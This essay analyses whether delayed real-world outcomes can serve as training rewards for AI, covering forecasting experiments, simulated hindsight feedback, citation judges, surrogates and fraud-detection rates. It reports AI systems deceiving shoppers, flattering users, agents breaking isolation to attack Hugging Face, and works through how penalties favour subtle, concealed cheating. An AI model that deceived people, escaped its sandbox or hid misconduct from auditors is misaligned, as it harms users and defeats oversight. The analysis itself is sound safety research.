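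Byrnes assumes that the reward only teaches the AI what to want, and that the AI can already plan well enough to earn it. In his scheme, the reward immediately follows the button press. The year's delay comes between the work and the press, and the AI handles it by planning.

The moon landing shows that people can combine skills learned from quick feedback into a project lasting years. NASA's engineers had never practised landing on the moon, but they had sat exams, tested engines and watched rockets fail, and most of that feedback came quickly. If an AI can combine skills in the same way, Byrnes is right that it doesn't need a thousand finished businesses to train on. Carlsmith's objection still holds for anything that quick feedback can't teach, such as which business plans tend to fail in their fifth year.

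Nobody has tested Byrnes's version on the brain-like systems he expects. The experiments below all use rewards the way Carlsmith had in mind, to teach a skill through many attempts.

### How delay slows learning

Training proceeds in steps, and each step starts from the model the previous step produced. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published recipe for training a model to forecast events, uses 16 questions per step and gets most of its improvement from the first 64 steps. When the answers are already on file, a computer can run those steps without waiting. If each step had to wait a week for its results, 64 steps would take more than a year, and with a year's wait they would take 64 years. Adding tasks to each step would make each change to the model more reliable but wouldn't shorten the wait.

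She could save time by setting new tasks every day without waiting for the old results. After the first year, results would arrive daily, but always for work by a year-old version of the model. Training on them might penalise mistakes that the current version no longer makes, and they wouldn't cover its new ones. If she had switched to a new model in the meantime, she could show it the old plans with their results, but the plans wouldn't be its own attempts.

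A long project also makes it harder to tell which actions led to the reward. Running a bakery for a year takes thousands of decisions, and the simplest kind of training gives all of them the same credit for the year's profit. Suppose only 100 decisions affect the profit, equally and independently. Each would account for 1% of the variation in profit, and a researcher would need results from about 800 bakeries to have a good chance of detecting any one decision's effect. With 1,000 decisions, the researcher would need about 8,000 bakeries. Training can make progress without measuring each decision's effect this reliably, but it will often reinforce bad decisions that were made in good years.

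### Waiting one day

The most direct way to test training on late results is to wait for them, as *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does every day. Its system collects upcoming events from 72 websites, turns them into yes-or-no questions and keeps about 500. One question was whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April would be 84–85°F. At 8 p.m. the model searches the web and gives a probability for each event. The system stores these attempts, looks up the answers the following evening, and then trains the model.

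The system scores each forecast with a penalty called the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 50% always costs 0.25. If an event's true probability is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p = q. The model therefore does best by giving its honest estimate.

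The model makes four forecasts for each question, and training compares them. Suppose it forecasts 90%, 70%, 50% and 20%, and the event happens. The squared-error penalties are 0.01, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.64, averaging about 0.25. Training makes the reasoning behind the first two forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the last much less likely. Comparing forecasts of the same event removes some of the luck, since an unpredictable event is equally unpredictable for all four.

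Han and colleagues trained three small models for eight days, then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose. The models also became better calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. In some cases the trained models beat GPT-5.4 with web search on a separate set of harder questions.

Models can learn from real results that arrive a day late. But after a day, the system still could not retrieve answers to about 36% of the questions. Some events had been postponed, and some websites were slow to publish. The system discarded these questions, including many it could have answered a few days later. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work. A developer who trained a model on business outcomes and discarded late results in the same way might exclude businesses that were failing slowly.

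The models could also look up betting odds during their searches, so some of what they learned may be how to find other people's forecasts. That skill is useful, but it wouldn't help with a business plan that nobody has bet on.

### Using events that have already happened

A developer can avoid waiting for outcomes by training on questions whose answers are already known. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, took 10,000 settled questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. They chose a random date before each question closed, showed a fairly small model only news headlines from before that date, and asked for a probability, which they could score immediately. In a further experiment, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from news and other dated material.

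The table gives average Brier scores on 1,265 later questions. The trained model's score comes from combining seven forecasts.

| Forecaster | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Somebody who always says 50% | 0.250 |
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 |
| The model after training | 0.190 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 |

The model improved enough to beat o1, but the people betting on Polymarket were still far ahead.

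The noise in real results caused trouble during training. An overconfident forecaster gains a little each time it is right and loses a lot the few times it is wrong. The standard training method divides each question's scores by how much they vary, which makes the rare large losses count for little more than the small gains. The model became overconfident as a result, and 39% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. It gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" 20 times at a press event. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, only 8% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model sometimes wrote in Chinese or produced gibberish. They reduced both problems by adding penalties for nonsense and for unexplained answers.

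Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a model only on generated questions. They froze a collection of news at a certain date, generated questions about what would happen next, and had a second model with access to later news decide the answers. After training on 5,120 questions, their model's average penalty on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 0.247 to 0.179. A model about seven times its size scored 0.211. The starting score was hardly better than the score for answering 50% every time, so the model may have improved partly by becoming less overconfident. All four researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, the company that developed the method.

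The main danger of training on past events is that the model may have memorized the outcomes, in which case it can earn a perfect score without learning to forecast. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested two GPT-6 models for this by giving them only the question, event and end date of various Polymarket bets. For most bets in the test period, the models stated an outcome as known, and about 98% and 99% of these outcomes were correct for the two models. They rarely did so for later bets.

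Answers can leak in other ways. A website may put the wrong date on an article, so Turtel and colleagues used another model to screen the test questions for headlines that revealed later events. They also used each training question only once, because a model that saw a question again after training on the answer would recall it. The model also can't search today's web, because it contains the answers. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) gave some models a tool for reading past revisions of Wikipedia articles.

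The safest way to prevent leaks is to ask only about the period after the model's training data ends, but then the developer has to wait for the outcomes. If that data ends in January and the developer starts training on outcomes in July, no question can span more than six months. Training on five-year results without leaks would require a model whose data ended at least five years earlier. The questions in *Future-as-Label* ran from a few days to several weeks.

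Forecasting also has an advantage over most work. A forecast of Dallas's temperature doesn't change the weather, so one day's weather is enough to grade any number of forecasts. But a bakery plan changes what happens to the bakery, so records of past bakeries show how other people's plans turned out, not how the AI's new plan would have done. Past results can therefore be used to train an AI to predict whether a plan will work, but not to directly reward it for writing a better one.

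### Simulating the consequences

Another way to avoid the wait is to show the rater a simulated result. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem with chatbots that advise people on what to buy. A customer who rates the advice immediately is rating her own forecast of how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot has just influenced that forecast, so it can earn a high rating by raising her hopes.

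In the main experiment by Liang and colleagues, a large language model played a customer who wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer could learn about three products only by asking the chatbot, which had a full table of their features, and then bought one or none. In ordinary training, the model playing the customer rated the conversation immediately, which is called foresight feedback. In the alternative, called hindsight feedback, it rated the conversation after being shown whether the purchased product had the feature.

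They also measured what the customer actually gained. She scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. If the product had the feature, she scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she had paid. With foresight feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true benefit fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way falsely told the customer that two televisions had 8K resolution. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and true benefit rose together, and the chatbot told her that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

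Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people.

| Average result | Trained on foresight feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Participants were equally pleased with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence that, at least for shopping, raters judge better when they know the result, although participants chose from set questions and read prewritten answers.

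It is weaker evidence that a simulation can supply the result, because the simulator in the main experiment only had to look up whether a television had a feature already listed in the table. To rate the bakery plan, it would have to predict how many people would walk past the shop and buy bread, which is what the owner couldn't judge.

Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulator is sometimes wrong. The simulator doesn't read the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot has no incentive to deceive. But the chatbot could still learn to give bad advice that the simulator mistakenly predicts will turn out well. For example, if the simulator overestimates how long cheap ovens last, the chatbot will learn to recommend them. Liang and colleagues also accept that one simple simulation may not be enough for decisions with many stages.

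### A judge trained on citations

Scientific papers take years to collect citations, but millions of old papers already have citation counts. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used these counts to train a judge model that can score a new idea immediately. The training data was about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. The model read the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasoned about them and predicted which had more citations, receiving a reward when it was right.

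Tong and colleagues tested the model on each pair of papers twice, once in each order, and counted it as right only if it chose the more-cited paper both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the larger judge's score from 70% to 83%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 82%. The trained judge did equally well on papers published after the period covered by its training data. It also improved on pairs in which both papers had ties to the same researcher, so recognising famous names can't explain all of the improvement.

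The judge did even better, at 88%, when Tong and colleagues had it predict which of two conference papers had received higher scores from reviewers. It may have learned something general about quality, but since it was given only titles and abstracts, it may instead have learned what makes a paper sound important. Reviewers' scores barely predicted citations among the accepted papers that Cortes and Lawrence studied, so a judge that agrees with reviewers isn't necessarily good at predicting which papers will last.

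Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. The second model proposed several follow-up ideas to a published paper, and the judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. A panel of three large language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's 81.5% of the time.

Most of that improvement didn't depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues used a judge that had never trained on citations, the panel still preferred the resulting ideas 73% of the time. Training the judge on citations therefore added 8.5 percentage points to that rate, though the panel was also predicting each idea's impact.

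Nobody carried out the ideas, so we don't know whether they work. Si and colleagues' experiment is a reason for caution, because the AI ideas that experts had rated higher at first ended up with lower scores after researchers tried them. The judge also learned from published papers, and most of their authors had presumably finished the work before writing the abstract, so it may be unable to distinguish those abstracts from equally impressive ones for methods that would fail.

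### Early measures in place of late ones

A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for an outcome that hasn't arrived yet. The bakery owner might use takings in the first three months to estimate whether a shop will last five years. One early measure may miss a lot, so the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several into a surrogate index, which is the average late outcome among past cases with the same early measurements. In symbols, if S stands for the early measurements and Y for the late outcome,

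index(s) = average of Y among past cases where S = s.

To test a new policy, a researcher assigns it at random, takes the early measurements and compares the average index in the two groups. For example, suppose 80% of past bakeries that met their three-month target survived five years, compared with 50% of those that missed it. The owner of a large chain opens some shops using an AI's plans and others using her staff's plans. After three months, 90% of the AI's shops have met the target, compared with 60% of the others. Almost five years early, the index predicts that 77% of the AI's shops will survive (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5) and 68% of the others (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5).

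The estimate depends on three assumptions.

- The two groups were alike to begin with, which random assignment should ensure.
- The policy affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. Two shops with the same early takings must have the same chance of surviving, whoever planned them.
- Early and late results are related in the same way in the new cases as in the old ones.

The second assumption fails if the AI meets its target by cutting prices and putting off repairs. Suppose only 60% of its shops that look successful early on then survive. Its overall survival rate will be 59% (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5), well below the staff's 68%, even though its early results were better. Adding the repair budget to the index might catch this, but the owner would first have to think of including it.

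The same thing happened in Liang and colleagues' experiments, where the early measure was the customer's immediate satisfaction and the late one was the customer's true benefit. In their study of 200 people, customers who were more satisfied also benefited more when the chatbot had trained on hindsight feedback, but satisfaction and benefit were not significantly related for the other chatbot's customers. An index built from the first chatbot's customers would therefore have badly overestimated how well the other one served people.

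Surrogates are especially risky as rewards. If the owner measures early takings but doesn't use them to train the AI, she can reasonably hope that they still predict later results as they did in the past. Once the AI's reward depends on early takings, training favours anything that raises them, including methods that no earlier shop had used.

### Which methods still use real outcomes

| Method | What produces the score | What somebody still has to check |
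|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The event itself | Cases with no clear result by the deadline |
| Past events | A recorded event | Leaked answers, and whether skill at forecasting helps with planning |
| Simulated consequences | A model's prediction | Whether the simulator is right about new advice |
| Judge trained on citations | A prediction learned from old papers | Whether it can judge ideas nobody has tried |
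| Surrogate | Early results and old records | Whether the old relationship still holds |

Waiting for outcomes and using past events are the only methods that score the AI's work against what actually happened, and the experiments with them involve forecasts that resolve within days or weeks. A citation judge or a surrogate index uses real outcomes once, to learn how to predict them, and then scores the work with its predictions. A simulator might not use real outcomes at all.

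A developer can check such a prediction by following a random sample of the AI's work until the results arrive. If the predictions for 300 plans match what happened, she has good reason to trust the predictions for similar plans. The sample has to come from the trained AI, because training encourages it to find plans that score well and then fail. If the outcome takes five years, she would learn of a mistake five years after she began rewarding it, unless an expert spotted it first.

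## Whether auditors, courts and the public notice

Byrnes relies on his lawyers and accountants, the police and the public to discover any hidden harm before he presses the button. Nobody has tested this on a business run by an AI. But economists have estimated how often somebody discovers the wrongdoing that people hide inside companies.

### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the 2001 collapse of the energy company Enron to estimate how many corporate frauds go undiscovered. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed too, and about a fifth of large American public companies had to replace it. Their new auditors were afraid of missing another Enron, so they had good reason to examine the books closely. So did journalists and short-sellers, investors who make money when a share price falls. Companies that had not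 used Andersen attracted less suspicion.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody expected Andersen to fall, so no company could have cleaned up its accounts in anticipation.

Suppose that fraud was equally common in both groups before the scandal, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients. The share of fraud that people discover in normal conditions is then

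(share of other companies caught) ÷ (share of former Andersen clients caught).

The study's figures imply that about 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) and about 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9%) had to correct their published accounts for something worse than a clerical error. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so about two thirds of these misstatements stayed hidden at companies without the extra scrutiny. Dyck and colleagues repeated the calculation for three other kinds of misconduct.

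| Kind of misconduct | Cases found | Estimated share discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Misstated accounts | 168 | 34% |
| All securities fraud that led to shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Misconduct that led to action by the US financial regulator | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate is 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). It combines the first two rows, because the new auditors were well placed to expose those kinds of misconduct. Exposing the misconduct in the other two rows depends more on other people, and Andersen's fall gave them less reason to act than it gave the new auditors. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for failing to disclose that much of its revenue came from fixing prices with its rival Christie's. An auditor would be unlikely to find such price-fixing.

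The true discovery rate may well be below a third, because some frauds at Andersen's former clients must have survived even the extra scrutiny, and because people were watching every company more closely than usual after Enron. But the estimate would be too low if Andersen's clients had already been more fraudulent than other companies. Dyck and colleagues looked at eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them.

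A bigger weakness is the small number of frauds. By the same arithmetic, only 7 of the 21 frauds in the first row were at former Andersen clients. If there had been 5, the estimate in that row would have been 41% instead of 29%. Nearly all the cases were also only allegations, because companies settle such lawsuits before a court decides whether anyone meant to deceive.

The scrutiny might only have brought forward discoveries that somebody would have made anyway. In that case, discoveries at the other companies should have caught up over the next few years. Dyck and colleagues looked at discoveries from 2004 to 2006 and found no significant difference between the groups, so much of the extra fraud would probably never have come to light without the scrutiny. However, for two of the three measures, this check used only about 50 cases.

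Whether people discover a fraud also depends on what they stand to gain from discovering it. The estimated discovery rate for frauds that lead to shareholder lawsuits was 29% at smaller companies and 47% at large ones. Dyck and colleagues attribute the difference to lawyers, who are more eager to sue a company with plenty of money to pay them.

The figure of a third is useful for Byrnes's argument because it covers several of his premises at once. To be counted, a fraud had to leave a visible trace, and somebody had to notice it in time and connect it with the company. In the invented example, where each of four stages works 80% of the time, 41% of failures are discovered. Dyck and colleagues' estimate is lower, although their window was about two years and the companies had auditors, shareholders and a regulator watching them. At that rate, an owner needs a clean record three times as long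 to show that failures are rare as they would if every failure were discovered.

We can't safely assume that the rate for AI work in general is also a third. The estimate concerns executives who had misled investors, and even for them, other methods give different answers. Dyck and colleagues' figures imply that 41% of large companies misstate their accounts in an average year, whereas *Fraud Power Laws*, a later economic study, cites estimates of 10% to 22% for misreporting. If the lower estimates are right, people must be discovering a larger share of misstatements.

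### How long the discovered frauds lasted

Byrnes also needs somebody to find the problem before his year ends. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about cases in which people abused their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, but about 44% lasted more than a year and 5% lasted more than five years. Frauds involving false financial statements were rare and lasted a median of 24 months. They also had the highest median loss, at $1 million, compared with $104,000 for all cases.

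Byrnes's year starts after he has withdrawn the money, so a fraud that the AI began early would have longer than a year to come out, but one that it began just before the withdrawal would have only about a year. An AI that runs the whole business is in the position of an owner or executive, whose frauds lasted a median of 23 months, compared with eight months for those of ordinary employees.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal auditors 15% and managers' reviews 13%. No other method exposed more than about 5%, including external audits and notification by the police, which are close to what Byrnes is relying on. Frauds exposed by these two methods had also lasted longest, a median of 18 months for external audits and 24 for the police. This may be because external auditors and police get the frauds that everyone else has missed, not because they are slow.

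Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and so accounted for nearly a quarter of all discoveries (0.43 × 0.55 ≈ 0.24). A business that an AI runs by itself has no employees to notice odd invoices. It would still have customers and suppliers, who gave 21% and 11% of the tips. Byrnes could make it easier for them to complain, which might lead to earlier discovery. Frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a formal way to report suspicions and 17 months at those without one. Those organisations probably differed in other ways too, so the reporting channel may not explain the whole difference.

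The public may not hear about a fraud even after someone discovers it. Once a fraud was uncovered, management learned of it in 64% of the cases the investigators reported to ACFE, and the media in 1%. Byrnes would presumably be told about a fraud at his own company. But a developer that wanted to reward its model for the business plans it writes for thousands of customers would hear about very few of the frauds discovered at their companies.

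Investigators eventually worked on all of these cases. A fraud that nobody discovers has no recorded length, so the typical fraud lasts longer than 12 months, but nobody knows how much longer.

### Why invented court cases are easy to find

Courts have produced the best public record of people catching mistakes in AI work. The legal analyst Damien Charlotin keeps a catalogue of court decisions involving AI errors, which once listed 1,459. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Most of these decisions involve citations of cases that do not exist.

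An invented case is unusually easy to expose because anybody can look it up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million real ones and flags any it can't find. The opposing lawyer has a strong reason to check, and the judge may well want to read the case. Neither has to understand the argument to discover that the case doesn't exist.

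In May 2026, a judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course for filing a brief with seven false quotations from earlier rulings. The rulings either did not contain the quoted words or meant something else (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026). A clerk had already caught other false quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the brief, to correct them, and filed the new version without reading it.

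The judge also granted part of what the lawyer had asked for. Charlotin says lawyers sometimes win despite invented citations, because they were right about the law anyway. A client who paid by results might therefore have been satisfied. The result of the motion partly hid the fault, which the judge found by examining the brief.

Other mistakes in legal work take more skill to catch. An AI can cite a real case for a point that the case doesn't support, which a lawyer can discover only by reading it carefully. It can also rely on a decision that a higher court has since overturned, and lawyers pay for databases that track this. Hicks also describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. She thinks that catching those mistakes takes a lawyer who knows both the client and the case. The client might lose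 and never find out that the brief was the reason.

The number of known cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. He may be right, because the fall is too steady to look like chance and checking citations has become easy to automate.

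But Charlotin counts only the invented cases that are discovered. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives three reasons an invented case may not reach his database: many probably go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the ones they spot, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. Charlotin notes on his own page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, that he tracks court decisions and that the number of false citations in filings must be larger.

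The count could also fall because AI systems' mistakes had become harder to see. If a new model no longer invented cases but misread real ones as often as before, the count in the database would fall sharply, but clients might be little better off.

### The same mistake in science

Scientists' papers contain invented references too, and few people seem to notice. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of 2.47 million biomedical papers published since the start of 2023. They searched four large databases for the title of every reference and found 4,046 references, in 2,810 papers, that appeared in none of them. Publishers had not responded to 98.4% of those papers, or all but about 45.

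Part of the explanation is that the problem is new. The rate was about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026, so publishers had had little time to deal with many of the papers. But journals also lack an opposing side with a reason to check references, though checking is as easy as it is in court. A reviewer gets no benefit from looking up 40 references, and a reader who can't find one will probably assume they mistyped the title. The invented references also look plausible because they fit the subject and name real researchers. Topaz's team checked 30 references in one urology paper and found that 18 were false.

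*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports a much higher count, at least 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Yin's audit covered three collections of early drafts as well as the biomedical archive that Topaz used, and found that moderators and journals catch only a fraction of invented citations. The broader coverage may not explain all of the difference between the two counts. If counts of nonexistent references can differ this much, an audit is unlikely to give a precise count of misleading arguments.

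Clients can miss such errors too. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government for a report it had prepared partly with AI. The report cited academic works that do not exist and misquoted a court judgment. The department that commissioned the report published it before an academic noticed the problem. He knew the field well enough to see that the report attributed a book to a colleague that she would not have written.

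The public embarrassment therefore did give the government a delayed outcome, and Deloitte paid a penalty. But it was an expert who happened to read the report who noticed the errors. Deloitte corrected the references and left the recommendations unchanged. Nobody had to decide whether the recommendations were good, although the government had presumably paid to find that out.

### How quickly AI companies' failures came to light

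Some failures show within days. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after finishing its release. Few auditors could match that speed. The model had an enormous number of users, and its flattery was crude enough for people to recognise.

Users' ratings had not revealed the problem before the launch. Presumably a single flattering answer is pleasant, and the fault is obvious only to someone who sees many of them or sees the model praise a terrible idea. In this case, waiting only confirmed what OpenAI's expert testers had already sensed.

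The public reacted quickly, which might give Byrnes some comfort. But OpenAI would have had a harder time noticing the flattery if the model had done it half as much, because users would have had less to complain about and the measurements that looked good before the launch would have still looked good afterward.

The company responsible for a failure can be slower to recognise it than the victim, as an incident in July 2026 shows. Between 11 and 13 July, somebody broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, at most five days after it happened. Four days later, OpenAI found that a large group of its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills.

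This was still fast, because companies watch for intruders and an intrusion leaves records. Other incidents took longer to reach the public. OpenAI did not disclose until late September that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. A developer that trained its agents each week on the incidents known by then would have rewarded them in the meantime for work it later regretted.

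### Whether the chance of discovery deters

Byrnes doesn't need to catch every dishonest act. He needs the AI to expect that dishonesty won't pay. If cheating brings a gain g, and discovery brings a loss L with probability p, then cheating is a bad bet when

p × L > g.

If people discover one third of frauds, the loss has to be more than three times the gain. Dyck and colleagues' confidence interval for the discovery rate runs from 24% to 45%. The loss has to be more than about 4.2 times the gain at 24%, and more than about 2.2 times at 45%.

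In practice, penalties are often smaller than that. A partial refund takes back only some of what the contractor earned, so by itself it can't deter anyone who has a fair chance of escaping notice. A fine of $1,000 may be less than the lawyer would have charged for writing the brief properly. Deloitte and the lawyer probably lost more from the damage to their reputations. Such damage may not deter an AI unless its future rewards depend on its reputation.

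In Byrnes's arrangement, the most the AI can lose is the button press. The earlier example compared an honest strategy that has a 60% chance of reaching the target with a dishonest one that has an 80% chance. If people expose a third of dishonest successes, the dishonest strategy earns the press about 53% of the time, so the AI does better by being honest. If they expose only 24%, it earns the press about 61% of the time, and the AI does slightly better by cheating. Dyck and colleagues consider both discovery rates plausible. At a discovery rate of one third, the AI does better by cheating whenever that makes it more than 1.5 times as likely to reach the target.

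Withholding the reward until the end has one advantage over fining somebody afterwards. A person who cheats today may give little weight to a fine two years away. Byrnes's AI gets nothing until the year is over, whether or not it has been honest, so if it discounts the future, it discounts the rewards it expects from honesty and from cheating equally.

An owner could also increase the loss by refusing all future rewards to an AI that she catches. In the *Fraud Power Laws* model, steep punishment can prevent large frauds even if nobody detects the small ones. That would help an owner with few auditors, who could let them ignore small frauds. But this is a theoretical result about people who run companies, and it requires a real chance of catching the large frauds.

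### A deterrent with a very small margin

In a passage Byrnes quotes in *Reward button alignment*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead proposed deterring an AI by reducing what it stands to gain. The AI receives a series of secret codes, or tokens, which are the only thing it values. The first token gives it 99% of its maximum possible satisfaction. The next gives it 99% of what remains, bringing the total to 99.99%, and so on. The operators can quickly destroy the tokens if the AI tries to take them.

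Bostrom supposes that an AI that cooperates has less than a 1% risk of losing its next token, while one that defects has at least a 2% risk. Suppose also that an AI that loses the token gets nothing, then or later. Counting only the first token, the two choices are worth

- cooperating: at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801
- defecting: at most 0.98 × 1 = 0.98.

In the second line, the 1 represents the maximum value, on the assumption that a successful defector gets everything it could possibly want. Cooperating still wins, but by only 0.0001. If the risk to an AI that cooperates rose from 1% to 1.02%, its guaranteed value would drop to about 0.9799, and cooperating would no longer be guaranteed to win.

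This makes the margin look smaller than it is, because an AI that cooperates goes on to collect more tokens. If it runs a 1% risk of losing everything before each one, its total is 0.9801 ÷ (1 − 0.0099), or about 0.9899. The advantage over defecting is then about one percentage point, a hundred times as large as it first appeared. That is still small, and it depends on the AI comparing risks of 1% and 2% accurately, so an AI that slightly overrated its own cunning would defect.

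The loss also has to be permanent. If the operators withheld one token from an AI they caught and then went on as usual, the next token would still give it 99% of its maximum. The AI would lose only about 1% by getting caught, and a 2% risk of that loss would hardly deter it.

Bostrom's scheme works with a much lower chance of catching cheating than Byrnes's needs. A 2% chance is enough if the AI has almost nothing to gain from cheating, but a one-in-three chance may be too low if cheating makes the target much easier to reach. At first sight, the auditors and courts described above could easily catch cheating 2% of the time.

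However, Bostrom counts anything short of the AI's best effort to look after its owner as defection. That includes overlooking a tax deduction or needlessly conceding a point in a legal brief, and the chance of anybody discovering those lapses may be close to zero. An AI that does its best can still lose the token. Bostrom points out that the owner might change her mind, raise the standard, fall ill, or fail to recognise that the AI has done its part. That last mistake is especially likely if she can't judge the work. If she wrongly withholds one reward in fifty, the AI runs a 2% risk even when it behaves perfectly.

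Bostrom recognized that his scheme assumes people can tell whether the AI's results are in their interest. Byrnes adds that developers don't know how to give an AI this kind of chosen final goal, so some of the details wouldn't work as written. In both schemes, an AI that can act to avoid discovery can lower its risk of being caught, and a fixed figure of 2% or 33% doesn't account for that.

### An audit is expert evaluation done later

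A fault can be discovered only if somebody is able to recognise it. When that person is an auditor, the owner is still using expert evaluation, but later and on a sample of the work.

Random audits can save a lot of time. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 bakery plans a year and an expert needs a day to examine each one. Examining them all would take 1,000 days, and auditing a random tenth would take 100. If the expert notices 44% of faults, as the reviewers in *EduPanel* did with planted errors, the chance of catching a single faulty plan is 4.4% (0.1 × 0.44). The penalty would have to be about 23 times the gain from cheating to deter an AI that cheats only once.

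Sampling works much better on faults that recur. If 50 of the 1,000 plans contain the same fault, the expert has about an 89% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.978¹⁰⁰). She can then search the other 900 plans for it, which should be quick now that she knows what to look for.

Later events also help her choose what to audit. She can start with the bakeries that failed or did suspiciously well, just as a clinic can re-examine the mammograms of women who later developed cancer. She can also compare the forecast with a year of takings, which an expert could not do on the day of delivery. For those reasons, a day of auditing may well be more useful than a day of reviewing. But if a plan contains a worthless insurance policy and the shop has never had a fire, the shop's results give her no reason to pick that plan. She will find the fault only if the plan is in her random sample and she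 reads the policy.

The collapse of Arthur Andersen is the best evidence that detecting fraud depends on how hard people look, not just on how much time passes. Andersen's former clients and other companies went through the same two years in the same economy, but auditors, journalists and investors scrutinized the former clients more closely and found about three times as much fraud there. Most of the frauds at the other companies therefore went undetected during those two years.

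Byrnes wouldn't have to hire the short-sellers, but they apply their expertise only because they can profit from betting against a large public company. Nobody is likely to make money by exposing a bad plan for a fourth bakery.

The break-in at Hugging Face was enough to show, without any evaluation of the agents' work, that the work was unacceptable, but finding out what had happened took specialists. In late August 2026, METR, which had asked maintainers to review AI-written code in an earlier study, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

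METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scoring them, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face couldn't have learned that from the damage, which might have looked the same either way. The difference matters for preventing another attack. A developer who thought the agents were after the answers might start by securing the answers better, but that wouldn't remove the agents' reason for breaking in if they were trying to work out how they would be scored.

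## When the AI hides its failures

A developer whose agents break into another company will penalise the agents and expect the training to make break-ins rarer. But she can penalise only the misconduct that somebody discovers, so the training also favours misconduct that nobody discovers. An executive who commits fraud usually gets caught once, if at all, whereas a model in training may get caught thousands of times, and every penalty changes it slightly.

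### How penalties can favour better concealment

Suppose a developer gives a model 1 point when its work seems to have succeeded, 0 when it openly fails, and −2 when somebody later discovers that it cheated. On 100 hard tasks, honest work would succeed half the time. At first the model cheats on all 100. It cheats crudely on 50 tasks, and people discover 60% of those cases. It cheats subtly on the other 50, and they discover only 5%.

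| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cheats crudely | 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.8 |
| Works honestly | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |
| Cheats subtly | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85 |

People discover about a third of the cheating at the start, and cheating scores only about 0.03 on average. Training compares the methods separately, so it moves the model away from crude cheating, towards honest work and even more strongly towards subtle cheating. A developer who knew only the averages would conclude that honesty was the better strategy.

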